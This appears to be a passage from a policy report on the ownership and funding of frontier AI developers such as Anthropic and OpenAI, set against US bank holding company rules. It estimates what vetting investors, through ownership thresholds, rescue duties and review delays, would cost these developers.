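| Early 2023 | $450 million | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| Late 2023 | Over $750 million | About $18 billion | 4% |
| Early 2025 | $3.5 billion | Over $60 billion | 6% |
| Late 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
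| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
| November 2026 | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion | 8% |

Since late 2023, each Anthropic funding round has involved the sale of less than 10% of the company, counting all investors together. Four investment firms led the $65 billion round in May. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that three of them, Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks, each invested $2 billion for a stake of about 0.2%.

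The three earliest rounds together raised only about $1.2 billion, but an investor could have bought a large stake in any of them for a few hundred million dollars. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the 2022 round. FTX collapsed that November, and his shares later went to new owners through its bankruptcy proceedings.

Amazon and Google also invested early, mostly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the exchange price at roughly $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Amazon had invested $13 billion by late 2026 and could have owned 23.8% of Anthropic if it had converted everything. At the November share price, $13 billion would have bought about 1.2%.

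### Reconciling the totals from the November listing

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. News reports gave at least four totals for the money raised because they counted different parts of the sale.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold by Anthropic | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | $79.4 billion |
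| Sold by the co-founders | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares for the underwriters | 147 million | $12.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Class N shares sold privately | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion | $119.5 billion |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* gives the split between Anthropic and its founders. Its headline figure adds the $26 billion private sale to the initial $81.3 billion, but leaves out the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) gives the later totals from Anthropic's statement.

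About $2 billion of the $119.5 billion went to the founders, which left $117.6 billion for Anthropic, or about $117 billion after fees. But *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Google's purchase used up $10 billion of financing it had already offered on conditions, and the chipmaker AMD's purchase used up another $2.5 billion. Anthropic therefore gained about $105 billion that nobody had previously promised, and got the other $12.5 billion sooner and with fewer conditions.

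Seven technology companies bought the Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. Financial Express lists $10 billion each from Nvidia and Google, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, about 12 times what Google paid for its new shares.

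The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, meaning that it includes shares people could still obtain through options, notes and similar rights. Amazon owns about 1.92 billion shares, which the prospectus gives as 14.6% of the outstanding stock. That implies roughly 13 billion outstanding shares, worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. Amazon's stake is therefore less than 14.6% of the fully diluted company.

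### OpenAI's rounds

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. Amazon could hold back $35 billion of this until OpenAI listed its shares or reached artificial general intelligence, but it had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

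OpenAI's next round was harder to raise. In October it sought about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion and hurried to get commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*. AI share prices then fell sharply. By 6 November OpenAI had received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reported that the round might reach $20 billion. The investors included Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX.

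OpenAI cut its target by at least a third even though its investors faced nothing like the bank ownership rules. As with the banks in late 2008, doubts about the business alone can deter private investors. These figures come mostly from unnamed sources. OpenAI does not plan to list its shares before 2027, so it has not had to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's.

### Developers inside larger companies

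Google and Meta develop frontier models inside much larger businesses and can pay for them from advertising revenue. An investor who wants a stake in Google's AI work has to buy shares in its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet was worth $3.49 trillion in mid-November, so a 5% stake would have cost about $175 billion. If the investor bought existing shares, none of that money would reach Google.

Elon Musk's xAI used to raise its own capital. In February 2026 it raised $3 billion from Humain, a Saudi AI company, as part of a $20 billion round. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), Humain became a significant minority shareholder, and its stake was expected to turn into shares in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, after the two companies merged. Humain would then own a smaller percentage of a larger company. SpaceX has since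 listed its shares, raising $75 billion, not counting any extra shares sold. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* says the listing concentrated power in Musk's hands.

Outside the United States, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion round in October.

### Who elects the boards

Anthropic has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of them through a special Class T share. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote. Founder LLC, which Anthropic's seven co-founders own, holds the Class F share. The ordinary Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9%.

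A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes, so any four of them can choose three directors, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute their vote because, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, the weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. Class A shareholders would then elect those three directors, and the trust would still choose its four.

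The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The trustees choose new members by majority vote, and each serves a renewable one-year term. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can replace the directors who make up a majority of the board.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The campaign group Not For Private Gain says that others can remove directors too, though only the Foundation can appoint them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on the Foundation's board. He owned no shares in the business as of February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026).

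Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. At both companies, the bodies that choose most of the directors can keep that power without buying shares, whereas a bank's controlling shareholder usually gets its power from the stock it has paid for.

### Known holders

The table shows the main known holders as of December 2026. Percentages marked "about" are press estimates or calculations from share counts and round sizes.

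| Developer and holder | Economic share | Votes on general matters | Board rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Elects four of seven directors |
| Anthropic: Founder LLC | None | 50.1% | Decides the other three |
| Anthropic: the seven founders' own shares | About 13% | About 11% | Through Founder LLC |
| Anthropic: Amazon | 14.6% | None | None |
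| Anthropic: Google | 13.4% | None | None |
| Anthropic: GIC | About 1% | About 1% | None reported |
| Anthropic: Spark Capital | Under 1% | Under 1% | One director before the listing |
| OpenAI: OpenAI Foundation | About 22% | Special voting rights | Appoints all directors |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | 27% reported, about 23% likely | Not reported | Cannot appoint directors |
| OpenAI: SoftBank | About 13% | Not reported | Cannot appoint directors |
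| OpenAI: Amazon | About 5% | Not reported | Cannot appoint directors |

GIC is a typical large financial investor. Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* reports that GIC put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic across three rounds and that its stake was worth about $15 billion at the listing price. The stake is about 181 million shares, or 1.0% of the fully diluted company and 1.4% of the outstanding stock. If they are all Class A shares, they carry about 1.2% of the general vote. In 2008, GIC invested $6.88 billion in Citigroup for a potential stake of about 4%.

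Microsoft's current stake is less certain, because the latest reported figure may be out of date. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI Group after a reorganization in October 2025, and CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, found the same percentage in Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026. The annual report valued the stake at $135 billion, which is 27% of OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. New investors bought 14% of the company in March 2026, so Microsoft would have had to invest about $33 billion to stay at 27%. Its total commitment since 2019 is $13 billion. If Microsoft bought no shares in 2026, it now holds about 23%.

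The same dilution would reduce the OpenAI Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%, if it has not sold any shares. But the Foundation has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation's existing equity was worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion.

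### What a large cheque buys

An investor that puts $30 billion into a company worth $1.25 trillion after the investment gets a stake of 30 / 1,250 = 2.4%. OpenAI's new investors have so far paid a total of $11 billion, which buys about 0.9% at that valuation. Investing $50 billion in a developer worth $150 billion beforehand buys 50 / (150 + 50) = 25%. OpenAI's valuation would have to fall by 88% for $50 billion to buy a 25% stake.

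The formula for the largest cheque under an ownership cap gives these limits for three developers with a single class of shares. The $4.5 billion in the last column is close to Anthropic's valuation in early 2023.

| Cap on one investor | Worth $1.25 trillion | Worth $150 billion | Worth $4.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9% | $64 billion | $7.7 billion | $232 million |
| 9.9% | $137 billion | $16.5 billion | $494 million |
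| 24.9% | $414 billion | $49.7 billion | $1.5 billion |

Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI would fit under the lowest cap at the November valuation. At the March valuation of $730 billion before the new money, the cap would have been about $38 billion. SoftBank reached a 13% stake by investing $64.6 billion over several rounds, according to Verdict's *OpenAI raises $110bn from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank ahead of IPO*. It must have bought much of that stake at earlier, lower valuations, because the same sum would have bought less than 8% at the March valuation.

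### Which holders would cross 5%, 10% or 25%

Under the Bank Holding Company Act's fixed tests, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls Anthropic because it elects a majority of the board, and the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group because it appoints all the directors. Founder LLC also controls Anthropic because it owns an entire class of the company's voting stock. The founders themselves each own about 3% of Class A, or roughly 22% if regulators count their shares together.

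Of the investors that supplied most of the capital, Microsoft and SoftBank each hold more than 10% of OpenAI's votes, assuming their shares carry ordinary voting rights. Microsoft holds more than 25% if the figure in its annual report is current, but less if the dilution estimate is right. Amazon holds about 5%, and whether it is above or below that level depends on how its stake is counted.

No outside investor is known to hold 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares. A 5% stake would cost about $32 billion at the listing price, and a 25% stake about $158 billion.

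Amazon and Google have no general voting rights at Anthropic, but each owns more than 10% of its total equity. Neither stake would exceed the one-third limit in the Federal Reserve's 2008 policy. Anthropic also caps Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon chose not to waive its cap and left some of its notes unconverted. The cap presumably uses a broader count of shares, because Amazon already owns more than 12% of the outstanding stock.

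The bank rules on share transfers and business dealings would also cause problems for Amazon and Google. Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon could sell its whole block to one buyer, that buyer would get about 20% of Class A and 10% of the general vote. The 2008 policy limited transfers to prevent this. It also restricted business between an investor and its bank, and Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and Google is one of its largest suppliers. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, though he found no evidence that a supplier had used these terms to pressure the company.

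### Holdings that are not public

Anthropic's prospectus does not name outside investors with less than 5% unless they were selling shares in the listing. More than 300 investors have backed the company, and most of what outsiders know about their stakes comes from press reports with unnamed sources. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* puts GIC, the venture capital firm Sequoia and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt at about 1% each, and Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed at under 2% each. Iconiq's 1.8% stake was worth about $17 billion at the May valuation. Spark held less than any of them but was the only venture firm known to have a director on the board, so a rule based only on percentages would have missed Spark.

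The current stakes of Temasek, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX in Anthropic are not public. Nvidia's full stake in Anthropic or OpenAI is not public either. Nvidia has put $10 billion into Anthropic's private sale on top of an earlier commitment of up to $10 billion, which Nolan (2026) reported. It also invested $30 billion in OpenAI's March round for about 3.5% of the company. OpenAI has not published a full list of its shareholders.

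Some investors hold their stakes through an additional intermediary. Before Anthropic's listing, some shareholders offered their shares to buyers through special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold an investment. Anthropic's share register may then name the vehicle but not the people whose money is in it.

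## What owner vetting would cost AI developers under different designs

US law does not appear to require investors to get approval before buying a stake in a company just because it develops AI. The closest US rule is a disclosure requirement in New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some investment-screening laws in other countries may cover AI companies.

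*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more. The state can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing, but it cannot reject an owner. OpenAI would have to name its Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank and perhaps Amazon. Anthropic may have nobody to name now that its shares trade publicly.

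The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can stop some foreign purchases but does not review American investors. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October and open for comment until 7 December, would bar Americans from many investments in AI developers in China and certain other countries. Publicly traded shares would stay exempt, so National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts that the ban would mostly affect private stakes and investments with governance rights. A domestic vetting law with the same exemption would cover investors in OpenAI but not investors in Anthropic.

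The main federal proposals would vet models instead of owners:

- Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, includes no bill that would vet the owners of US developers in its section on developers.
- U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have officials license the organizations that assess developers' safety, and check that those organizations are financially independent of the AI industry. Steptoe's summary mentions no such check on a developer's own investors.
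- Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a dangerous model with a judge's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.
- Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body to test models before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea, while Anthropic's chief executive preferred a federal agency.

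There is no proposal to vet owners, so any estimate of what vetting would cost US developers is about possible rules. Vetting also has no declared supporters or opponents. Critics of particular investors come closest to supporting it. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objects that Abu Dhabi's government owns part of Anthropic while the company warns against authoritarian AI.

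### The ownership threshold

A lower threshold means that more of the money a developer raises is delayed until approval. OpenAI's March 2026 round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The table applies three thresholds to that round, assuming that all the new shares carried ordinary votes and that no investor already had clearance.

| Threshold | Investors caught | Money waiting for approval | Share of the round |
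| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Amazon, SoftBank | $37 billion to $80 billion | 31% to 66% |
| 10% | SoftBank | Up to $30 billion | 25% |
| 25% | None | $0 | 0% |

The range in the first row depends on how much Amazon would invest at once. If it invested up to the 5% line, only the remaining $7.4 billion would be delayed. If it invested nothing at first, the whole $50 billion would be delayed.

A rule based on votes would have affected Anthropic much less. No outside investor is known to hold 5% of its voting shares, so even the lowest threshold might not have delayed any of the $212.6 billion it raised in 2026.

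AI investors would probably keep their stakes just below a vetting threshold, as many bank investors did. That would do little at present to limit how much a large developer could raise, because one investor could put $64 billion into a company worth $1.25 trillion before the investment and still own less than 5%.

### One-time approval or continuing duties

If approval brings no further duties, the investor's main cost is the wait. Waiting 60 days to invest $30 billion costs about $590 million, or 2% of the investment, assuming, as for banks, that the money earns 3% in government bonds instead of 15%.

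Continuing duties copied from the Bank Holding Company Act would burden AI developers far more, mainly because of the ban on unrelated businesses. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all develop AI, but Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, Meta runs social networks, and SpaceX launches rockets. Each would have to give up either its AI work or nearly everything else. Amazon and SoftBank could not take control of any developer.

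An AI developer could favour its owner's other businesses, as Congress feared banks would, by giving them better models or more computing capacity than it gives their competitors. Limits on dealings between a developer and its owner, like the limits on a bank's loans to its affiliates, would reduce that risk without forcing anyone to sell a business. Regular reports on who controls a developer would also be a light burden, since bank investors objected much less to reporting than to selling their other companies.

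### A duty to fund the developer in trouble

A bank's owner has to support the bank, partly to protect depositors and the deposit insurance fund. The same duty for an AI developer's owner would mostly benefit the companies that sell the developer computing capacity, because most of the developer's commitments are to them.

The duty would also fall on the bodies that control Anthropic and OpenAI, and those bodies might be unable to pay. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no stake in Anthropic to sell, and the OpenAI Foundation's shares would be worth least when OpenAI needed help.

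An outside investor would look closely at how much it might have to pay. In a hypothetical case, a developer's shares have fallen in value from $280 billion to $70 billion, and a rescuer offers $30 billion for 30% of the enlarged company. The developer has promised to buy $200 billion of computing capacity over several years. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* mentions a report that about 80% of Anthropic's commitments could not be cancelled, and the same proportion here would be $160 billion. In this example, there is a one-in-five chance that the developer fails and its owner has to pay.

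| Duty on the rescuer | Largest payment | Expected cost | Share of the $30 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for security during a bankruptcy | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.3% |
| Guarantee 5% of all commitments | $10 billion | $2 billion | 7% |
| Guarantee everything non-cancellable | $160 billion | $32 billion | 107% |

Suppliers could reduce the last figure by reselling some of the unused capacity. Even if they recovered half, the expected cost would exceed half of the investment, and probably no rescuer would accept it. The 5% guarantee resembles the cap in the 1991 banking law, and a rescuer could allow for it in the price.

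The Common Dreams article calls on Congress to require financial backstops from developers. It also explains that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for harm after it happens, which is impossible for a large enough catastrophe. The small duty in the first row is easier to defend because it helps prevent harm. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they protect their model weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to copy a model, but a bankrupt developer may have no money left to protect them.

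### Nonvoting shares

The Federal Reserve counts nonvoting shares at banks. If a 10% threshold for AI developers also counted nonvoting shares, Google would have needed approval for the $10 billion of Anthropic shares it bought in November, which made up about 8.5% of what Anthropic raised that month. Under a 25% threshold, neither Google nor Amazon would have needed approval, even if Amazon had converted all its notes.

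Liberty rescued New York Community Bancorp quickly by paying first and getting most of its votes later. A vetting law that counted nonvoting shares before the investor could pay would prevent AI developers from raising money this way. The law could instead require investors to disclose nonvoting shares and let officials review the investors' influence, without making the developer wait for the money.

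### Supply contracts

Large computing contracts are often hard to end early, and the Federal Reserve would count that against an investor in a bank. These contracts are also far bigger than the business ties it allowed. Warburg Pincus and its affiliates could do up to $1 million of business a year with Webster, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033.

A rule that kept major suppliers from investing could have cost Anthropic most of the $26 billion it raised from seven technology companies in November. That $26 billion was 22% of what it raised that month. Amazon and Nvidia supplied $80 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in its March round.

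But a chip company that owns no shares can also threaten to stop deliveries. Congress could instead require suppliers to give notice before cutting off a frontier developer, or require developers to disclose the terms on which a supplier can cut them off. Those rules would also cover suppliers that own no shares, and they would not block any investment.

### Review time

CFIUS reviews give some idea of how long an AI ownership review might take. CFIUS considered 347 transactions in 2025. It cleared 67% of them in the first stage, which lasts 30 days for a short filing and 45 for a full one, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. About 55% of full filings went on to a second 45-day stage, according to Mondaq's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy In 2025*. The president prohibited only two of the transactions, so most investors had more reason to worry about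 delay than refusal. These figures exclude the more than 120 days that year when lapses in government funding stopped the clock.

Delay is most expensive when the investor can still back out. If the shares fall, it withdraws, and if they rise, it buys at the old price. In effect the developer has given it an option to buy. For an agreement at the current market price, the option's approximate value as a share of the investment is

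0.4 × σ × √T,

where σ is the annual volatility of the share price and T is the wait in years. The table applies this to a $30 billion investment with an assumed volatility of 60%.

| Length of review | Investor's lost return | Value of the right to withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days (Mitsubishi's approval in 2008) | $0.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 45 days (first CFIUS stage) | $0.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
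| 90 days (both stages) | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 210 days (both stages plus 120 days of stopped deadlines) | $2.1 billion | $5.5 billion |

A contract that binds the investor unless officials refuse approval would remove most of the effects listed in the last column. Citigroup would have needed such a contract with Abu Dhabi, because the bank's shares fell sharply during the 60 days a review would have taken.

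### Repeat investors and emergencies

Officials can do much of their checking before a deal exists. CFIUS is testing a Known Investor Program, in which foreign investors supply information about themselves before any filing. A Treasury official said the program should start early in 2027 (The National, *US expects to roll out fast track foreign investment programme next year*, 2026). As proposed, it would admit investors that have dealt with CFIUS before, have a clean compliance record and have few ties to adversary countries (Hughes Hubbard, *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*).

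This would suit investors that buy into AI developers repeatedly. GIC bought Anthropic shares in three rounds, and SoftBank has invested in OpenAI several times. The groups that obtained charters to buy failed banks bought about three each, so one examination often covered several purchases. But an investor that appears only in a crisis will have no record with the agency. The most recent applicant for a shelf charter took about 22 months to reach the bidding stage, so an optional programme is little use to an investor that applies after a crisis has started.

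An emergency procedure could let the rescuer buy nonvoting shares immediately and receive votes after approval. Congress would also have to decide what happens if officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval would protect the developer from a government shutdown, but it could let through an investor that nobody had examined. It would be safer to let the investor keep its shares without votes until officials return to work.

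### Three regimes and three investors

The following regimes are invented, though each borrows from bank law:

- **10% approval only.** Anyone who acquires 10% of the votes needs one approval, which takes up to 60 days. The law adds no later duties and ignores nonvoting shares.
- **Full holding-company regime.** The tests of control, the equity limits of the 2008 statement and the continuing duties all apply to AI developers. Supply contracts count as a source of influence.
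- **25% approval with a passive-investor exemption.** Approval is necessary at 25% of total equity, but not for investors who hold only nonvoting shares and take no board seat or veto.

A sovereign fund invests $12.5 billion for 1% of a developer worth $1.25 trillion. A chipmaker buys $10 billion of nonvoting shares in the same developer, which is also one of the chipmaker's large customers. A third investor rescues a different, troubled developer by buying 30% of it for $30 billion.

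| Investor | 10% approval only | Full holding-company regime | 25% approval, passive investors exempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign fund, 1% | No review | No review in practice | No review |
| Chipmaker, nonvoting shares | No review | Risk that officials find a controlling influence | Exempt |
| Rescuer, 30% | Full sum at once if most shares are nonvoting at first | Accept the duties, or keep votes below 15% | $23 billion at once with votes, the rest after approval |

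None of the three regimes would address Biddle's concern, because small government stakes fall below every threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1% would subject many ordinary financial investors to vetting. A better trigger would be a right to appoint a director, use unreleased models or see technical information. This would have covered Spark, whose director sat on Anthropic's board before the listing, but not an investor that has only money in the company.

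The chipmaker would probably not control the developer under bank precedents, since it owns under 1% and has no votes, but it could not be sure, because officials would also weigh its contracts. If they ruled against the chipmaker, it could sell the shares and keep its chip business, so its possible loss is limited. It would still want written assurance before investing, and providing that for every supplier would take the regulator time.

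Under the 10% rule, the rescuer could immediately buy $7.7 billion of voting shares and $22.3 billion of nonvoting shares, then exchange the nonvoting shares for voting ones after approval. Under the full regime, it could also invest the whole $30 billion without becoming a holding company, since 30% is less than one-third of total equity. It would hold about $12 billion of voting shares and $18 billion of nonvoting shares and could name one director, which might suit a pension fund. A rescuer that wanted to replace the managers would have to accept the continuing duties, and if it owned other companies, it would probably decide not to invest.

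The 25% rule costs developers the least but has the largest gaps. An investor with 24% of the votes and two directors would not face review. The passive exemption would cover even a supplier that owned a third of the equity and provided all the developer's computing capacity.

### Smaller developers

Low thresholds are hardest on young companies, which sell larger stakes in each round. Anthropic's first two rounds sold 27% and 19% of the company, so an investor that took most of either round would have crossed a 10% threshold. If a review costs $3 million in legal fees, that is 2.4% of Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021 but 0.01% of a $30 billion investment. A start-up also has less cash to cover its expenses while it waits for the review.

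Exempting smaller developers would help. The FRONTIER Act defines a large frontier developer as one that has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. Anthropic had raised only $704 million by the end of 2022, so it probably would not have met that definition.

But the exemption would also have covered the 2022 round that Sam Bankman-Fried led, months before his exchange collapsed. Early investors can buy large stakes cheaply and still own them when the developer becomes important. The law could require existing large holders to apply for approval when a developer outgrows the exemption, so that start-ups can raise money freely and officials review the owners later. This would work only if officials were willing to make an early backer sell. New York's requirement to list former 5% owners is a weaker version of this idea, because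 it covers the previous five years but only requires disclosure.

### Passive investors and unchecked founders

Vetting could also make developers' founders less accountable. If AI investors made passivity commitments like those in banking, including a promise not to threaten to sell their shares, they would lose most of the little influence they have over these companies.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds could check AI developers by refusing them money. It compares this to Parliament's old power to refuse money to the Crown. An investor that has promised not to threaten to sell its shares could not openly check a developer this way.

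Investors might equally use their influence to demand faster releases. The Common Dreams article predicts that quarterly reporting to public shareholders, together with large computing commitments, will make it harder for Anthropic to pause. The bank record doesn't show which way AI investors would push, though the Federal Reserve decided in 2020 that the possibility of investors leaving helps discipline managers. A passive exemption for AI could therefore let investors argue, vote and threaten to sell, and forbid only board seats, vetoes and special access to technology.

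### What approval could prevent, and how officials could misuse it

The best argument for vetting now is that it would cost large developers little while valuations are high, and would give them settled rules before a crisis. The Federal Reserve issued its 2008 statement a week after Lehman failed, when investors had little time to learn new rules and less money to invest. Vetting could also reveal who is behind the special purpose vehicles that some investors use to hold shares in AI companies.

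However, an investor with 2% of the shares and no director on the board has little effect on whether a model is dangerous. Testing the model addresses that danger more directly, whoever owns the company. Vetting adds most when an owner can obtain model weights or replace the people who run the company, which is a reason to limit it to such owners.

Officials could also use approvals to punish developers they dislike or to win unrelated concessions, which was Justice Stevens's complaint about the Federal Reserve in the Lincolnwood case. AI developers have more reason to worry, because the federal government already has large disputes with them. The Straits Times reports that the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The power to delay Anthropic's next $65 billion in funding would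 have given officials much more leverage in both disputes. Fixed criteria, deadlines and court appeals would limit the risk, though a developer short of cash might give in before a court could rule.

### Where the bank comparison fails

No public fund insures an AI developer's creditors, so its suppliers and lenders can lose their own money and have a reason to watch it. The case for vetting its owners therefore has to be based on harm to outsiders from theft, misuse or loss of control of its models.

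A shortage of capital also affects the public differently in AI than in banking. A bank short of capital cuts its lending, but an AI developer would buy less computing capacity and probably improve its models more slowly. That would hurt its shareholders and customers. But Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down, and anyone who agrees with him might count part of the lost investment as a benefit, at least if foreign competitors slowed too.

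When a bank fails, the FDIC takes it over and decides who may bid. A failed developer would more likely go through an ordinary bankruptcy, where creditors want the highest price. A buyer could acquire the model weights and hire the staff without buying any shares in the company, so a law that covered only share purchases would not apply. An AI vetting law would need to cover purchases of frontier models as well as developers. New York's disclosure rule partly does this, because a developer must renew its filing whenever ownership of a frontier model changes.

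The third difference is that suppliers are among the main investors and may be the most likely rescuers. Suppose $10 billion of new money would raise the value of a troubled developer's shares by $7 billion, and the other $3 billion would make its creditors safer. Even an investor that owned every share would lose $3 billion. But if the rescue preserved a contract on which a chipmaker expected to earn $5 billion, a chipmaker that owned every share would gain $2 billion. Barring suppliers under rules modeled on bank law could therefore exclude the only private investors with a reason to help. But investing would also give suppliers more power over a customer that already depends on them. A regulator might accept their money on condition that they supply the developer's competitors on equal terms.

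### When public capital would become the fallback

As with banks, ownership limits matter more as valuations fall. One investor cannot provide all of a $30 billion rescue once the developer's existing shares are worth less than the amounts in the table.

| Limit on one investor | Existing shares worth less than |
| --- | --- |
| 9.9% | $273 billion |
| 24.9% | $90 billion |
| Just under one-third | $60 billion |

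Three unconnected investors, each taking 9.9%, could together provide $30 billion to any developer worth more than about $71 billion. If approval were quick, a single investor could go above the threshold. Vetting alone would therefore leave a developer dependent on public money only if its value had collapsed and approval was slow, or if the duties that followed approval drove investors away.

The government might still decline, because it owes an AI developer's creditors nothing, whereas a bank failure costs the FDIC money. Officials would need another reason to act, such as that the armed forces rely on a model or that a hostile buyer might obtain its weights. The amounts could be large. If private investors had supplied only half of the $212.6 billion that Anthropic raised in 2026, the gap would have been about $106 billion, or about half of what the Treasury put into banks through the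 Capital Purchase Program.

Current plans for public stakes do not account for this. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would have the government collect 50% stakes as a tax instead of buying shares, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that cabinet members disagreed over whether to put the shares in children's savings accounts or a sovereign wealth fund. The head of an AI trade association told Semafor that the companies needed federal rules more than cash.

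If the government had to rescue an AI developer, it would become an owner and would also review anyone who offered to replace it. An AI vetting law that copied the Bank Holding Company Act's exemption for governments would exempt the government from vetting as an owner, even though it can also order developers to suspend their models.
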